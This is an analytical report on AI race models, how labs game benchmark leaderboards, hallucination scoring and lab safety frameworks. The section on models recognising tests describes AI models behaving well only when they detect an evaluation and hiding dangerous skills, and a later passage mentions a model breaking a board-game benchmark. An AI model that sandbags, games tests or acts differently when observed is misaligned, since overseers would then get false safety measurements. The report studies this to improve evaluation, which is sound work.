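They illustrate the model with the Cold War. In the 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile programme. The US Air Force believed the United States was far behind, and the country built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Sputnik, by contrast, was a public demonstration by a rival that was only slightly ahead, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. The parallels are loose, because the missile race began with false information and both examples show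 how fast the countries worked but give little evidence of how much safety they gave up.

A large gap may not make a very hostile rival more cautious. Emery-Xu and colleagues' *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of races between states, finds that a weak or only moderately hostile follower holds back a risky technology until it has caught up, but that a wider gap raises the risk when hostility is high.

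AI labs whose models score within a point or two of each other are in the same position as team A when it learns that B has 1.4. Public scores would then intensify the race if small leads win most of the customers. Publishing scores could also raise decisiveness, because customers read the same leaderboards as the labs. In the models, raising decisiveness and showing rivals where they stand are separate changes. Gan considers a rule under which labs would publish all their research, which works differently from publishing scores because it lets a follower use the leader's discoveries.

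### Releasing now or testing first

Choi and colleagues study two equally capable labs that don't know whether their products are safe. In the first of two periods, each lab either releases its product or tests it. After a release, everybody learns whether the product is safe. If it isn't, the lab pays for its share of the damage and withdraws the product. A lab that tested decides in the second period whether to release. When both labs are on the market, they split the profit and any liability, equally if they released in the same period. If one lab released earlier, it keeps more than half of the market.

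Suppose a safe product earns $10 million per period, an unsafe one costs $90 million in liability, and 12% of products are unsafe. Releasing in the first period loses $2 million on average (0.88 × 10 − 0.12 × 90). If the test is perfect, waiting avoids this loss, so the labs' combined profit is highest when both wait.

But suppose an early lab keeps 75% of the market against a late one. If both products are safe, a head start earns it an extra $2.5 million in the second period. When faults are independent, both products are safe 77% of the time, so the head start is worth $1.9 million. That is slightly less than the $2 million it costs, so a lab will wait if its rival waits. But if the rival releases early, releasing early too costs only $1 million, because the two labs share the first-period loss. So there are two equilibria, one where both labs wait and one where both release early, as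 in the race driven by fear of missing out.

Now suppose the labs use such similar technology that their products are either both safe or both unsafe. Both are then safe 88% of the time, and the head start is worth $2.2 million. Each lab releases early whatever the other does. Similar technology makes premature release more likely because a head start is useful only against a rival that later releases a safe product.

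Setting liability at the correct level doesn't prevent this. Choi and colleagues' condition is *L* = *D*/(1 + *C*), where *L* is liability, *D* is total harm and *C* is what buyers gain for each dollar of profit. If *D* is $180 million and *C* is 1, the correct liability is $90 million, as in the example. With two labs, the condition aligns their combined profit with society's interest, but each lab still wants to get ahead of the other. Liability would have to exceed $110 million for waiting to be the only equilibrium.

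They suggest reducing the first-mover advantage and making AI systems less alike, for instance by supporting open-weight models and giving academic researchers more computing power. Open-weight models might reduce the first-mover advantage but make AI systems more alike if many companies build on the same one.

When tests are imperfect, a lab can also learn by watching what happens to its rival's product. Choi and colleagues show how this changes the outcome as products become more likely to be unsafe. They set liability equal to one period's profit and weight both periods equally. The results below assume that an early lab keeps 75% of the market.

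| Chance that a product is unsafe | How competition can change early release |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | No change: both release early, which also maximises combined profit |
| 50 to 60% | Both may release when combined profit would be higher if they waited |
| 60 to 73% | One or both may wait when combined profit would be higher if both released |
| Above 73% | No change: neither releases early |

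Whether these problems occur also depends on how accurate the test is and how similar the products are. The table assumes that labs avoid the equilibrium driven by fear of missing out. If they don't, premature release can happen at higher risks too. The percentages are high because liability is low. With liability at nine times profit, as in the previous example, early release stops being profitable at a risk of 10% instead of 50%.

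When labs release early too rarely, the cause is free-riding. Suppose profit and liability are both $100 million, 65% of products are unsafe, the two labs' products always share the same fault, and a test catches it 70% of the time. If both labs release early, each expects to make $2.5 million. If only one does, it expects to lose $3.75 million, while its rival learns whether the product is safe without risking liability and expects to make $8.75 million. If both wait, each expects to make $0.9 million. Each lab does better by waiting, whatever the other does, although both would earn more if they both released early.

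There is "too little" early release only when judged by the labs' profits. Choi and colleagues find that when the harm to outsiders is large and the two periods count about equally, society does best if both labs wait, so free-riding makes people safer in that case.

The labs in this model keep their test results private. If they shared them in the free-riding example, a fault would go undetected only if both labs' tests missed it, and the chance of that is 9%, down from 30% with one test. Each lab's expected profit from waiting would rise from $0.9 million to $14.6 million. But a lab that finds a fault gains nothing by warning its rival, so it might keep quiet unless the two had agreed in advance to share.

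The assumption that a lab can withdraw an unsafe product also matters. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but an open-weight developer can't recall one that people have downloaded. If a fault stays hidden for years, as Meltdown did, a lab learns very little from watching a rival's release.

### Seeing a rival stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He said, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh quote this exchange and ask why stopping together is difficult.

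In their model, two firms improve their technology at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can't restart. The risk of a disaster at any moment depends on how advanced the leading firm's technology is, and it falls to zero once both firms have stopped. A firm that stops keeps earning money from what it has built, though it loses customers if its rival continues.

Each firm compares the hazard rate with the rate at which its profit would grow if it continued. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with time in years, the hazard rate starts at 20% a year and grows at a rate of 40% a year. A firm level with its rival can increase its profit at a rate of 80% a year, with 30 points from better technology and 50 from taking customers. The hazard rate reaches 80% after 3.5 years, so a firm that expected its rival to stay at its current level would stop then.

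If firms see each other's decisions immediately, neither goes beyond this point. Stopping there first is safe because the rival will see it and also want to stop. A firm whose rival had made no progress would stop after 1.9 years, when it had 87% of the market and few customers left to win. A close rival gives a firm more reason to continue, so the more advanced of two competing firms never stops earlier than that.

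These bounds don't make the race safe. In this example, the chance of disaster reaches 44% at the lower bound and 78% at the upper one. For values like these, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which both firms continue to the upper bound. If being ahead didn't attract customers, both bounds would fall to one year and the chance of disaster would fall to 22%.

Slow detection can remove the upper bound. In another example, the hazard rate is 100% a year and the discount rate is 10%. Continuing raises a firm's profit at a rate of 50% a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of 25%. If both firms stop now, each is worth ten years of its present profit. If both race forever, each is worth 1.2 years' profit. If one stops and its rival never notices, the firm that stopped is worth 0.7 years' profit.

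If each firm could immediately see that its rival had stopped, both would stop at once. If a firm takes more than 15 years on average to notice, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, because neither firm gains by stopping first. A firm gains by stopping first even if its rival has only a 6% chance of noticing before a disaster, because a safe future is worth so much more than the race.

Even with faster detection, the firms continue past the upper bound for a while because each would like the other to stop first. When detection is fast, this extra time is on average roughly proportional to the detection delay.

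### A rival that might never stop

A firm may also doubt that its rival would ever stop. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rival is either "rational" and would stop if it expected the other firm to do the same, or "crazy" and would never stop. With the numbers above and an average detection delay of two years, the model has three zones.

| Chance that the rival is rational | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both firms always race forever |
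| 9 to 17% | Rational firms may stop together at once, or may race forever |
| Above 17% | Two rational firms will probably stop, and more surely as trust rises |

In the top zone, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most 4% if each thinks the other has a 50% chance of being rational.

Detecting a stop sooner can hurt before it helps. Suppose there is about an 8% chance that the rival is rational. Racing forever is then worth 1.18 years of present profit. If rational firms plan to stop today, following the plan is worth 1.51 years, however long it takes to detect a stop. The next table gives the values of two other choices in the same unit.

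| Average detection delay | Keep going until the rival has clearly stopped | Stop first, while a rational rival waits for proof |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.42 | 0.86 |
| 1 year | 1.65 | 1.07 |
| 3 months | 1.82 | 1.31 |

With a four-year delay, a firm does best by stopping as planned, since waiting for proof would mean racing for years. With a one-year delay, the wait is short enough that waiting for proof is worth more than 1.51, so the plan to stop together fails. Stopping first is still worth less than racing, so neither firm stops. With a three-month delay, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a rational rival will soon follow. The harmful range in this example is about seven to 28 months.

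At this level of trust, both firms are rational less than 1% of the time, so the harmful range hardly changes the overall risk of disaster. But the thresholds can be much higher. Suppose the hazard rate is 40% a year and the discount rate is 30%, while continuing raises a firm's profit at 35% a year and lowers its rival's at 30%. With a two-year delay, neither firm ever stops unless its rival is at least 69% likely to be rational. More monitoring might then do little good until labs had some other reason to trust each other.

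### When shared ruin drops out

Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, another version of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives the algebra behind the argument that a larger catastrophe does not deter racing. Let *V* be the value of winning, *π* the chance that the AI is safe, *D* the cost of ruin to each side and *I* the cost of deployment. If the winner takes everything, the two sides expect

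leader: *π*·*V* − (1 − *π*)·*D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − *π*)·*D*

The ruin term is the same whether a firm leads or follows, so it cancels out when the firm compares the two. Leading is better whenever *π*·*V* exceeds *I*.

Suppose winning is worth $100 billion, deployment costs $10 billion, the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, and ruin costs $1 trillion. The leader expects to lose $130 billion and the follower expects to lose $200 billion, so leading is better by $70 billion. If ruin cost $10 trillion, both would expect to lose far more, but the difference would still be $70 billion.

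The ruin term is the same whether the firm leads or follows only because Tan assumes that the rival will deploy immediately, with the same risk, if the firm does not. Suppose instead that the rival might also hold back, and that neither side then gains or loses anything. If the chance that the rival deploys is *q*, the follower expects to lose $200 billion × *q*, so waiting is better than leading if *q* is below 65%. If ruin costs $10 trillion, waiting is better if *q* is below 96.5%, so a larger catastrophe now discourages racing. A larger catastrophe also discourages racing if the rival would use the extra time for safety work. If that work raised the chance of safety from 80% to 90%, the follower in the original example would expect to lose $100 billion, which is better than leading.

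Tan's result therefore describes firms that are sure their restraint would change nothing. Some labs may believe this, but evidence about their rivals could change their minds. That possibility also weakens Tan's claim that a smaller disaster would not slow the race by itself, since it could do so if it persuaded each lab that the others had become more cautious.

Liability would bring the loss from ruin back into the comparison, but the formula in Tan's draft is wrong. It implies that zero liability is enough when the winner takes everything, whereas the draft's own equations require the leader to owe at least *D* on top of its share of the common loss.

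Tan also considers a firm that thinks it is more careful than its rival. If it puts its own chance of safety at 80% and its rival's at 75%, leading reduces the expected cost of ruin by $50 billion, and the advantage of leading grows from $70 billion to $120 billion. The larger the potential catastrophe, the more eager such a firm is to race. Tan notes that the heads of several AI companies have justified racing in this way. If two labs each think they are the safer one, at least one is mistaken.

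### What a score doesn't tell a rival

These models support different kinds of disclosure, and none supports publishing everything. A dash means the model does not cover the question.

| Model | Revealing capability | Revealing safety work | Revealing a decision to wait or stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Usually raises risk | – | – |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Raises risk mainly when small leads are decisive | – | – |
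| Choi and colleagues | – | Shared test results could help labs with similar products | – |
| Fudenberg and Koh | – | – | Helps if detection is fast, but can hurt when trust is low |
| Tan | Helps early in the race, may hurt near the end | Helps if labs underestimate each other's care | Helps if it shows that a rival would also wait |

Tan discusses the effects of monitoring capability informally rather than deriving them from the equations. A leader that sees its rival is years away can take its time, but a follower that sees the leader is about to finish may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything.

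The case for revealing safety work is stronger, but it depends on how thorough that work is. If labs copy each other, as players tended to in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, a lab might become more careful when it sees that a rival tests thoroughly, but less careful when it sees that the rival has cut its testing.

Benchmark scores mainly reveal capability, which is where the race models differ most. They are also a slow way to detect that a rival has stopped training. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that rivals see a lab's internal capabilities only after a delay, when the lab deploys them. A lab could stop training tomorrow and keep releasing finished models with rising scores for months. If a lab releases nothing, rivals can't tell whether it has stopped training or is keeping its best model for its own research. Tan suggests checking the hardware instead, which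 could show that training had stopped without revealing how good the latest model was.

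## AI benchmarks as a contest between labs, 2018 to 2026

In 2018, AI chip makers adopted benchmark rules much like those that processor and database makers had already developed. AI model labs compete under looser rules, and some of the old tricks for raising scores have returned.

### Timing a whole training run

MLPerf is a set of tests of how fast computer systems train and run AI models. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) credits SPEC and the TPC as the inspiration for MLPerf. Many of MLPerf's designers worked for companies that sold chips, including Intel, Nvidia and Google.

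Training speed is easy to misreport, because a system can do more steps per hour by calculating with less precise numbers, but the model may then learn less from each step. If the system does 30% more steps per hour but the model needs 40% more steps, the whole run takes 8% longer. MLPerf therefore times training until the model reaches a fixed quality, such as 74.9% accuracy at recognising what is in a photograph. Chance affects how long this takes, so vendors run the image tests five times and the others ten times. MLPerf drops the fastest and slowest runs and averages the rest.

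Vendors can enter two divisions. In the closed division, everybody trains a mathematically identical model and may adjust only a short list of settings, so differences in time come mostly from the hardware and software. In the open division, vendors may change the model and the training method but must use the same data and the same measure of quality. *MLPerf HPC* (2021), which describes a version for supercomputers, reports that open entries were between 1.12 and 3.38 times as fast as the best closed ones on the same machines. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019), which covers running finished models, also requires vendors to document how their open entries depart from the closed rules.

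Competitors review each other's entries, and can read all the code, before MLPerf publishes them. During the review, a vendor may copy a rival's settings and resubmit its own result. This has much the same effect as the publication rule in Gan's race model, since a vendor gains no lead from a setting that its rivals can copy. MLPerf also has a category for systems that customers can buy or rent, where the software must be supported for general use. This discourages vendors from building systems just to score well on the benchmark.

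The best results on 16-chip systems improved by an average of 1.3 times in the six months between the first two rounds, although the hardware was the same and some quality targets had risen. Mattson and colleagues attribute part of the gain to rule changes and better code for the benchmark itself, but believe much of it reached ordinary users through improved software.

An MLPerf time excludes some of what a buyer pays for, including starting the system, reformatting the data and up to 20 minutes of preparing the model. It also doesn't measure cost. Between the same two rounds, the number of chips behind the fastest results rose by an average of 5.5 times, so a record time could simply reflect a bigger machine. The early rounds listed the number of chips but not their price or power use. One test used a data set small enough to fit entirely in memory, a weakness similar to that of SPEC's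 matrix300. MLPerf publishes no overall score because no weighting of the tests would suit every buyer.

### Ranking models by vote

MLPerf holds a model's quality fixed and measures time. Labs compete on quality, which is harder to define. In 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley started Chatbot Arena, which lets users judge it. A user types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site was later renamed LMArena and then Arena.

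Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which has the same form as the formula for winning a race in Emery-Xu and colleagues' work. If one model's rating is *d* points higher than another's, it should win a share of their contests equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A model rated 100 points above another beats it 64% of the time, while a 17-point lead means winning 52% of the time. Small leads still matter because dozens of models may be rated within a few points of each other.

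*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these contests and found that some labs had tested many unreleased versions of a model under anonymous names. Meta tested 27 versions on the main leaderboard in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten. The labs did not have to publish the scores of versions they dropped.

To measure how much this helped, Singh and colleagues entered one model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models ranked between them. They also entered two versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

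LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the margins of error for the two identical copies, about 20 points either way, overlapped, so the difference could have been due to chance. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a lab that can see several noisy scores and publish one of them will choose one that is high partly by chance.

### The best of 27

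The size of this advantage depends on how much the scores vary. If a lab tests *k* versions whose scores follow a normal distribution, the best score will on average be 0.56 standard deviations above the mean when *k* is 2, 1.54 when *k* is 10 and 2.0 when *k* is 27.

A margin of error of 20 points implies a standard deviation of about 10. If all 27 versions are equally good, the highest-scoring one will look about 20 points better than it is. Real versions also differ in quality. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points, noise raises the standard deviation of the measured scores to √(15² + 10²), or about 18 points. The table shows what the lab gains on average by publishing only the best score.

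| Versions tested | Equal versions: gain from luck | Differing versions: gain at first | Differing versions: gain after many new votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 10 points | 7 points |
| 10 | 15 points | 28 points | 19 points |
| 27 | 20 points | 36 points | 25 points |
| 50 | 22 points | 41 points | 28 points |

LMArena's main defence is that the part of the gain that comes from luck fades as users keep voting after a release. In its own simulation, luck adds only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That is plausible, because with 3,000 votes against evenly matched rivals, the standard deviation should be about six points, which would put the best of 50 about 14 points too high.

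LMArena is also right that the simulation by Singh and colleagues proves little about the size of the effect. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena objects that the simulated gain depends entirely on the spread of scores the researchers chose. Their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. If scores are normally distributed, the first gain requires a standard deviation of 65 points and the second requires 27.

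The note treats the lasting part of the gain as harmless, since helping a lab find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. This holds if voters prefer the more useful model, but if they prefer flattery or neat formatting, the lab has found the version that best suits their tastes. A lab that enters only one version also misses the gain, whether or not its models are worse. LMArena replies that any developer may enter as many versions as the site has room for, and that it published this policy in March 2024. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic labs in the months they studied, so developers at least did not use the policy equally.

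Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which sells models in competition with the labs they criticised. A competitor has a motive to exaggerate its rivals' faults, but also to look for them, as in the processor contests.

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, ask how large a lead must be before luck is an unlikely explanation. If a lab tests one model that is no better than a rival with an exactly known score, it has a 5% chance of getting a lead of 1.6 standard errors or more. With 27 independent attempts, the chance that at least one reaches this lead is 1 − 0.95^27, or 75%. But versions of one model are not independent, because they tend to fail on the same questions. Yang and Chen calculate that 27 such versions are equivalent to 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how alike they are. To keep the chance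 of a lucky lead at 5%, the required lead would have to rise to about 2.3 to 2.8 standard errors.

Outsiders can't know how many versions of a model a lab tested or how similar they were, so Yang and Chen give a range of corrections instead of a single one. But small gaps between scores are often a bigger problem than hidden versions. Yang and Chen checked 394 pairs of adjacent models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their average score on six tests. In 391 of those pairs, the gap was too small to show that the higher-ranked model was better, even if the lab had tested only one version.

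### A model made for the leaderboard

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, but a different model, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", had ranked near the top of Chatbot Arena. The experimental model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with many emoticons, according to The Decoder. The arena published more than 2,000 of that model's contests. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, it said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to please voters. The version that people could download ranked 32nd when the arena tested it.

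Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the arena's rules did not expressly forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled this one experimental. Oracle had used a similar defence for its database option in 1993. But Meta did not mention that the score came from a different model than the one it was giving away. According to The Decoder, Yann LeCun, who was then leaving as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the team had used different models for different benchmarks and that "results were fudged a little bit".

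Maverick ranked 15th of the 101 models that Epoch AI was tracking at the time, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*. Like ATI with its graphics card, Meta had a respectable product and risked its reputation to move it up the rankings.

Arena has since tightened its rules. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires a lab that shows a model before release to confirm in writing that the released model will be identical. If it differs, Arena removes the score until it has tested the public version. Scores from anonymous tests stay "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after the release. These rules address the Llama 4 problem and the luck in a best-of-27 score. Labs can still make the lasting gain, because they may test many versions and Arena gives them the results privately. Singh and colleagues had recommended that Arena publish every score and limit each lab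 to perhaps three versions at a time. Willison argued that hiding the other scores rewards labs for gaming the system and deprives the public of useful information.

Private testing is now a business. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that the evaluation service Arena sells to labs and other companies had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June. Arena therefore depends on revenue from some of the companies it ranks, as Futuremark did, and a rule against private tests could cost it money. Arena has many customers, so no single lab has the influence over it that Nvidia had over 3DMark. But its only direct competitor closed in March, so labs and buyers who distrust its ranking have no other large public vote to use.

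### Questions the model has seen before

Contamination means that a model's training data included the questions in a test. It can happen without bad intent, because labs train models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, where many tests appear with their answers.

Suppose a model can solve 60% of the questions on a test, but its training data included the answers to a fifth of them. It gets all of that fifth right and 60% of the rest, so it scores 68%. It then ranks above a better model that can solve 64% and has seen none of the answers. The simplest check is to write new questions of the same difficulty, on which the first model would fall back to 60%. Open-weight models lag by more time on private tests than on public ones, which is consistent with this effect.

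A lab can also train on questions that merely resemble those on the test. Singh and colleagues trained copies of a model on different mixtures of data. Raising the share of Chatbot Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%, but improved its performance on other tasks little. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters. Labs also had very unequal access to arena data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together received 30%.

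One defence is to keep part of a test secret, as Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many fields, did in 2025. Secrecy is imperfect, because testers have to send the questions to a lab's computers to examine a model that runs there. Another defence is to use new questions, which Arena gets from its users. Epoch AI also runs a benchmark of unsolved mathematical problems, whose answers cannot leak because they are not yet known.

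Outside audits can find other faults in a test. Epoch AI began publishing reviews of benchmarks in October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that of eight benchmarks in one batch, Epoch AI rated one "Verified" and three "Flawed", and lacked the information to judge the other four. Models can also expose faults. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found a way to break a board-game benchmark. In the processor contests, engineers had to find such tricks themselves.

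### Tests that wear out in a year

A test is saturated when the best models score close to the maximum. When FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to the newsletter Latent Space. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says the model had reached the limit of what this test and two others could measure.

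Humanity's Last Exam has stayed useful slightly longer. The best score in the paper that introduced it in January 2025 was 8%, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% using tools. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, Llama 4 Maverick scored 0% in 2025, and the best score is now 96%. By comparison, SPEC could use its 2006 processor benchmark suite for 11 years.

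When models score near the top of a benchmark, their scores no longer reliably show which is better. Suppose model A's odds of solving a question are three times model B's. On a 100-question test of medium difficulty, A might average 75% and B 50%, and B would almost never finish ahead. On an easy test of the same length, with the same ratio of odds, A would average 99% and B 97%, and B would tie or win about one time in five. Some of the few remaining errors may also be correct answers marked wrong because of mistakes in the answer key.

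The tournament model predicts that labs at the top will put less effort into a saturated test. They compete instead on a newer test where the gaps are still wide. The new test is more useful to buyers, but testers have had little time to find its faults. If good tests take a year to build and models saturate them in 14 months, buyers will often have to choose between a saturated test and an unproven one.

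### Scores and paid work

Labs can make real progress on a test without their models becoming equally useful. Epoch AI examined this in October 2026 by giving six models 11 tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and grading the results by the standards it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

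A November round covered six models, including the next ones from both labs. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly level at the top of Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks.

The 17-point gap is large but uncertain, because it comes from a small number of tasks. If there were 11 tasks again and the difference between the two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the standard error of the average would be about 7.5 points, and the gap would be just over twice that. Epoch AI is also a single employer with unusual work, and the models might rank differently at a law firm or a factory.

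Hong and colleagues suggest why benchmark results differ from performance at work. Test makers often design benchmarks to distinguish new models from older ones, rather than from people. They also prefer tasks that are easy to grade, which is the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described. Labs sometimes train for the test as well.

A combined score also hides strengths and weaknesses. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits up the results behind Epoch AI's index. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164 but trailed it in software engineering by 164 to 167. A company that wanted a model to write code would have done better with Claude Fable 5.1.

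### Scoring a model's guesses

Some qualities related to safety are easy to score, such as whether a model admits that it doesn't know something. Most tests give no credit for admitting this, so a model can only gain by guessing. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, takes off a point for each wrong answer and gives zero for declining to answer, so guessing improves a model's expected score only if the guess is more than 50% likely to be right.

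The test also produces what Artificial Analysis calls a hallucination rate. Of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, this is the share it answers wrongly instead of declining to answer. In autumn 2026, the rate varied widely among leading models.

| Model | Share of failed questions on which it guessed wrongly |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
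| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

Wrong guesses can lower a model's ranking even when it gets more questions right. Artificial Analysis gives Gemini 4 Carbon an overall score of 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 48. Those scores imply that Opus answers about 65% of the questions correctly and Carbon about 59%. But Opus also gives wrong answers to about 17% of the questions, compared with 5% for Carbon. When the models answer, about one in five answers from Opus and one in 14 from Carbon would be wrong. The questions are hard, so both models should do better in ordinary use.

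A model can get a low hallucination rate simply by declining to answer. In an earlier set of results, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably declines to answer nearly everything. The combined score accounts for this by giving zero to a model that always declines.

When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched this test in November 2025, the best model scored only slightly above zero. Within a year, the top score was 54. Publishing the scores may have encouraged labs to make their models guess less, but models that know more also score higher, so the contest can't explain all of the improvement.

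Labs also publish their own hallucination rates. On the day it launched GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI changed the model's rate on its announcement page from 4.2% to 2%, according to Fortune (2026). It also lowered the previous model's rate from 12.2% to 9.4%, which suggests that it had changed its method for both. OpenAI said the corrections were meant to give its best estimate. They made the improvement look larger, with the old model's rate 4.7 times the new one's instead of 2.9 times. OpenAI chose the test, ran it and corrected the result in public, whereas a TPC auditor would have had to approve the number before it was published. The 2% rate is also so far from the 59% that Artificial Analysis found for the next version that the two hallucination rates almost certainly measure different things.

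### Safety scores that rise with capability

Guessing is one of the easier safety problems for competition to correct, because customers notice wrong answers. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) set out to measure a different weakness, which many other safety tests have. If larger, more capable models automatically score better on a safety test, a lab can report progress on safety when it has only built a more capable model.

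The researchers first gave each of several dozen models a capability score. They calculated it by combining the models' results on a dozen ordinary tests, using the weights that captured the most variation between models. For models trained to chat, this score accounted for 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 100% if the order is identical and zero if the rankings are unrelated.

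Researchers at the time often used Chatbot Arena to measure how well models follow human wishes, and its scores had a 62% correlation with capability. The figure for MT-Bench, a similar test, was 79%. For comparison, the mathematics sections of the two main American college entrance exams have a correlation of 82%. Ren and colleagues count any correlation below 40% as low.

Such tests may still be useful despite the correlation, because a model that misunderstands instructions can be dangerous, and a more capable model misunderstands fewer. But these scores could not show whether a lab had done any safety work beyond making its model more capable. A low correlation does not make a test good either, as Ren and colleagues point out, since a test that measures nothing in particular would also have one.

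Those results come from 2024 models, and newer tests can separate the two qualities better. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the most capable models available but guesses far more often than Gemini 4 Argon, so a lab can't lower its hallucination rate just by building a stronger model. Labs now advertise such qualities too. At launch, OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its best model at following human intentions, citing a new test it had designed itself. If customers care about such claims, labs have a reason to improve, but also a reason to choose tests on which they do well.

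### When the model recognises the test

Engineers programmed Volkswagen's cars and some graphics drivers to detect tests. A language model may learn to distinguish tests from ordinary use without anybody intending it, because tests often contain clues, such as invented companies or a suspiciously easy chance to misbehave. By 2025, researchers had found that leading models could often tell when they were being tested.

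Suppose a model does something harmful in a share *b* of ordinary tasks, recognises a share *a* of its tests and always behaves well when it recognises one. The tester then measures a harm rate of

*b*·(1 − *a*)

If models behave well whenever they recognise a test, a model from lab A with a true rate of harmful behaviour of 1% that recognises half of its tests will score 0.5%. A model from lab B with a true rate of 2% that recognises 90% of its tests will score 0.2%, so the more dangerous model will look safer. Models probably get better at recognising tests as they become more capable, so measured safety could rise with each new model even if behaviour in ordinary use stayed the same. A model could also hide dangerous skills when it recognises a test for them, which would make that score too low as well.

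Futuremark made trivial changes to its test so that graphics drivers would no longer recognise it. Such changes are less likely to work with a language model, which can infer from the whole situation that it is being tested. Testers can make their tests more like real tasks. They can also look for remarks about testing in the model's written reasoning, although a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

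Thorough testing also takes more trials when a model can recognise tests. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 tasks, a tester needs about 300,000 trials. If the model recognises 90% of them as tests, the tester needs about three million, which requires more computing power or a longer delay before release.

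## Safety practice at the labs and attempts at common rules, 2023 to 2026

Testers need more time when models can recognise their tests, but labs seem to have been giving them less. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had allowed some testers less than a week to examine o3, its next model. Testers of GPT-4 had six months before its release in 2023, and one of them said some dangerous abilities were found only after two months. The newspaper's sources blamed competition for the shorter testing time. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

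Both accounts could be true. Software that runs 20 times as many trials a day can do in one week what took the old methods 20 weeks. But it does little to help testers find out why a result looks odd. The number of days spent testing is therefore a poor measure of the safety margin, though a fall from months to days leaves much less time to deal with surprises.

Reports on the tests also came late. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, promised the White House that they would publish reports on important new models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report about three weeks later, explaining that the first version had been experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI, which had not made the 2023 promise, released Grok 4 in July and published a report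 in August.

When a report came late, customers had to choose a model without it, and the promise included no penalty for delay. A late report doesn't prove that the testing was late or poor.

### What a lab may do if its rival is careless

A lab's safety framework is its written policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and which safeguards it must add if it finds them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy said the company would pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI recklessly.

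The exceptions soon widened. In October 2024, Anthropic added that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached the same level of danger without equivalent protection. OpenAI put a similar clause in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Before relaxing a safeguard, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It would also have to remain more protective than the rival.

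In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development even if its competitors did not. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new policy requires Anthropic to publish regular risk reports and match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. Anthropic would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

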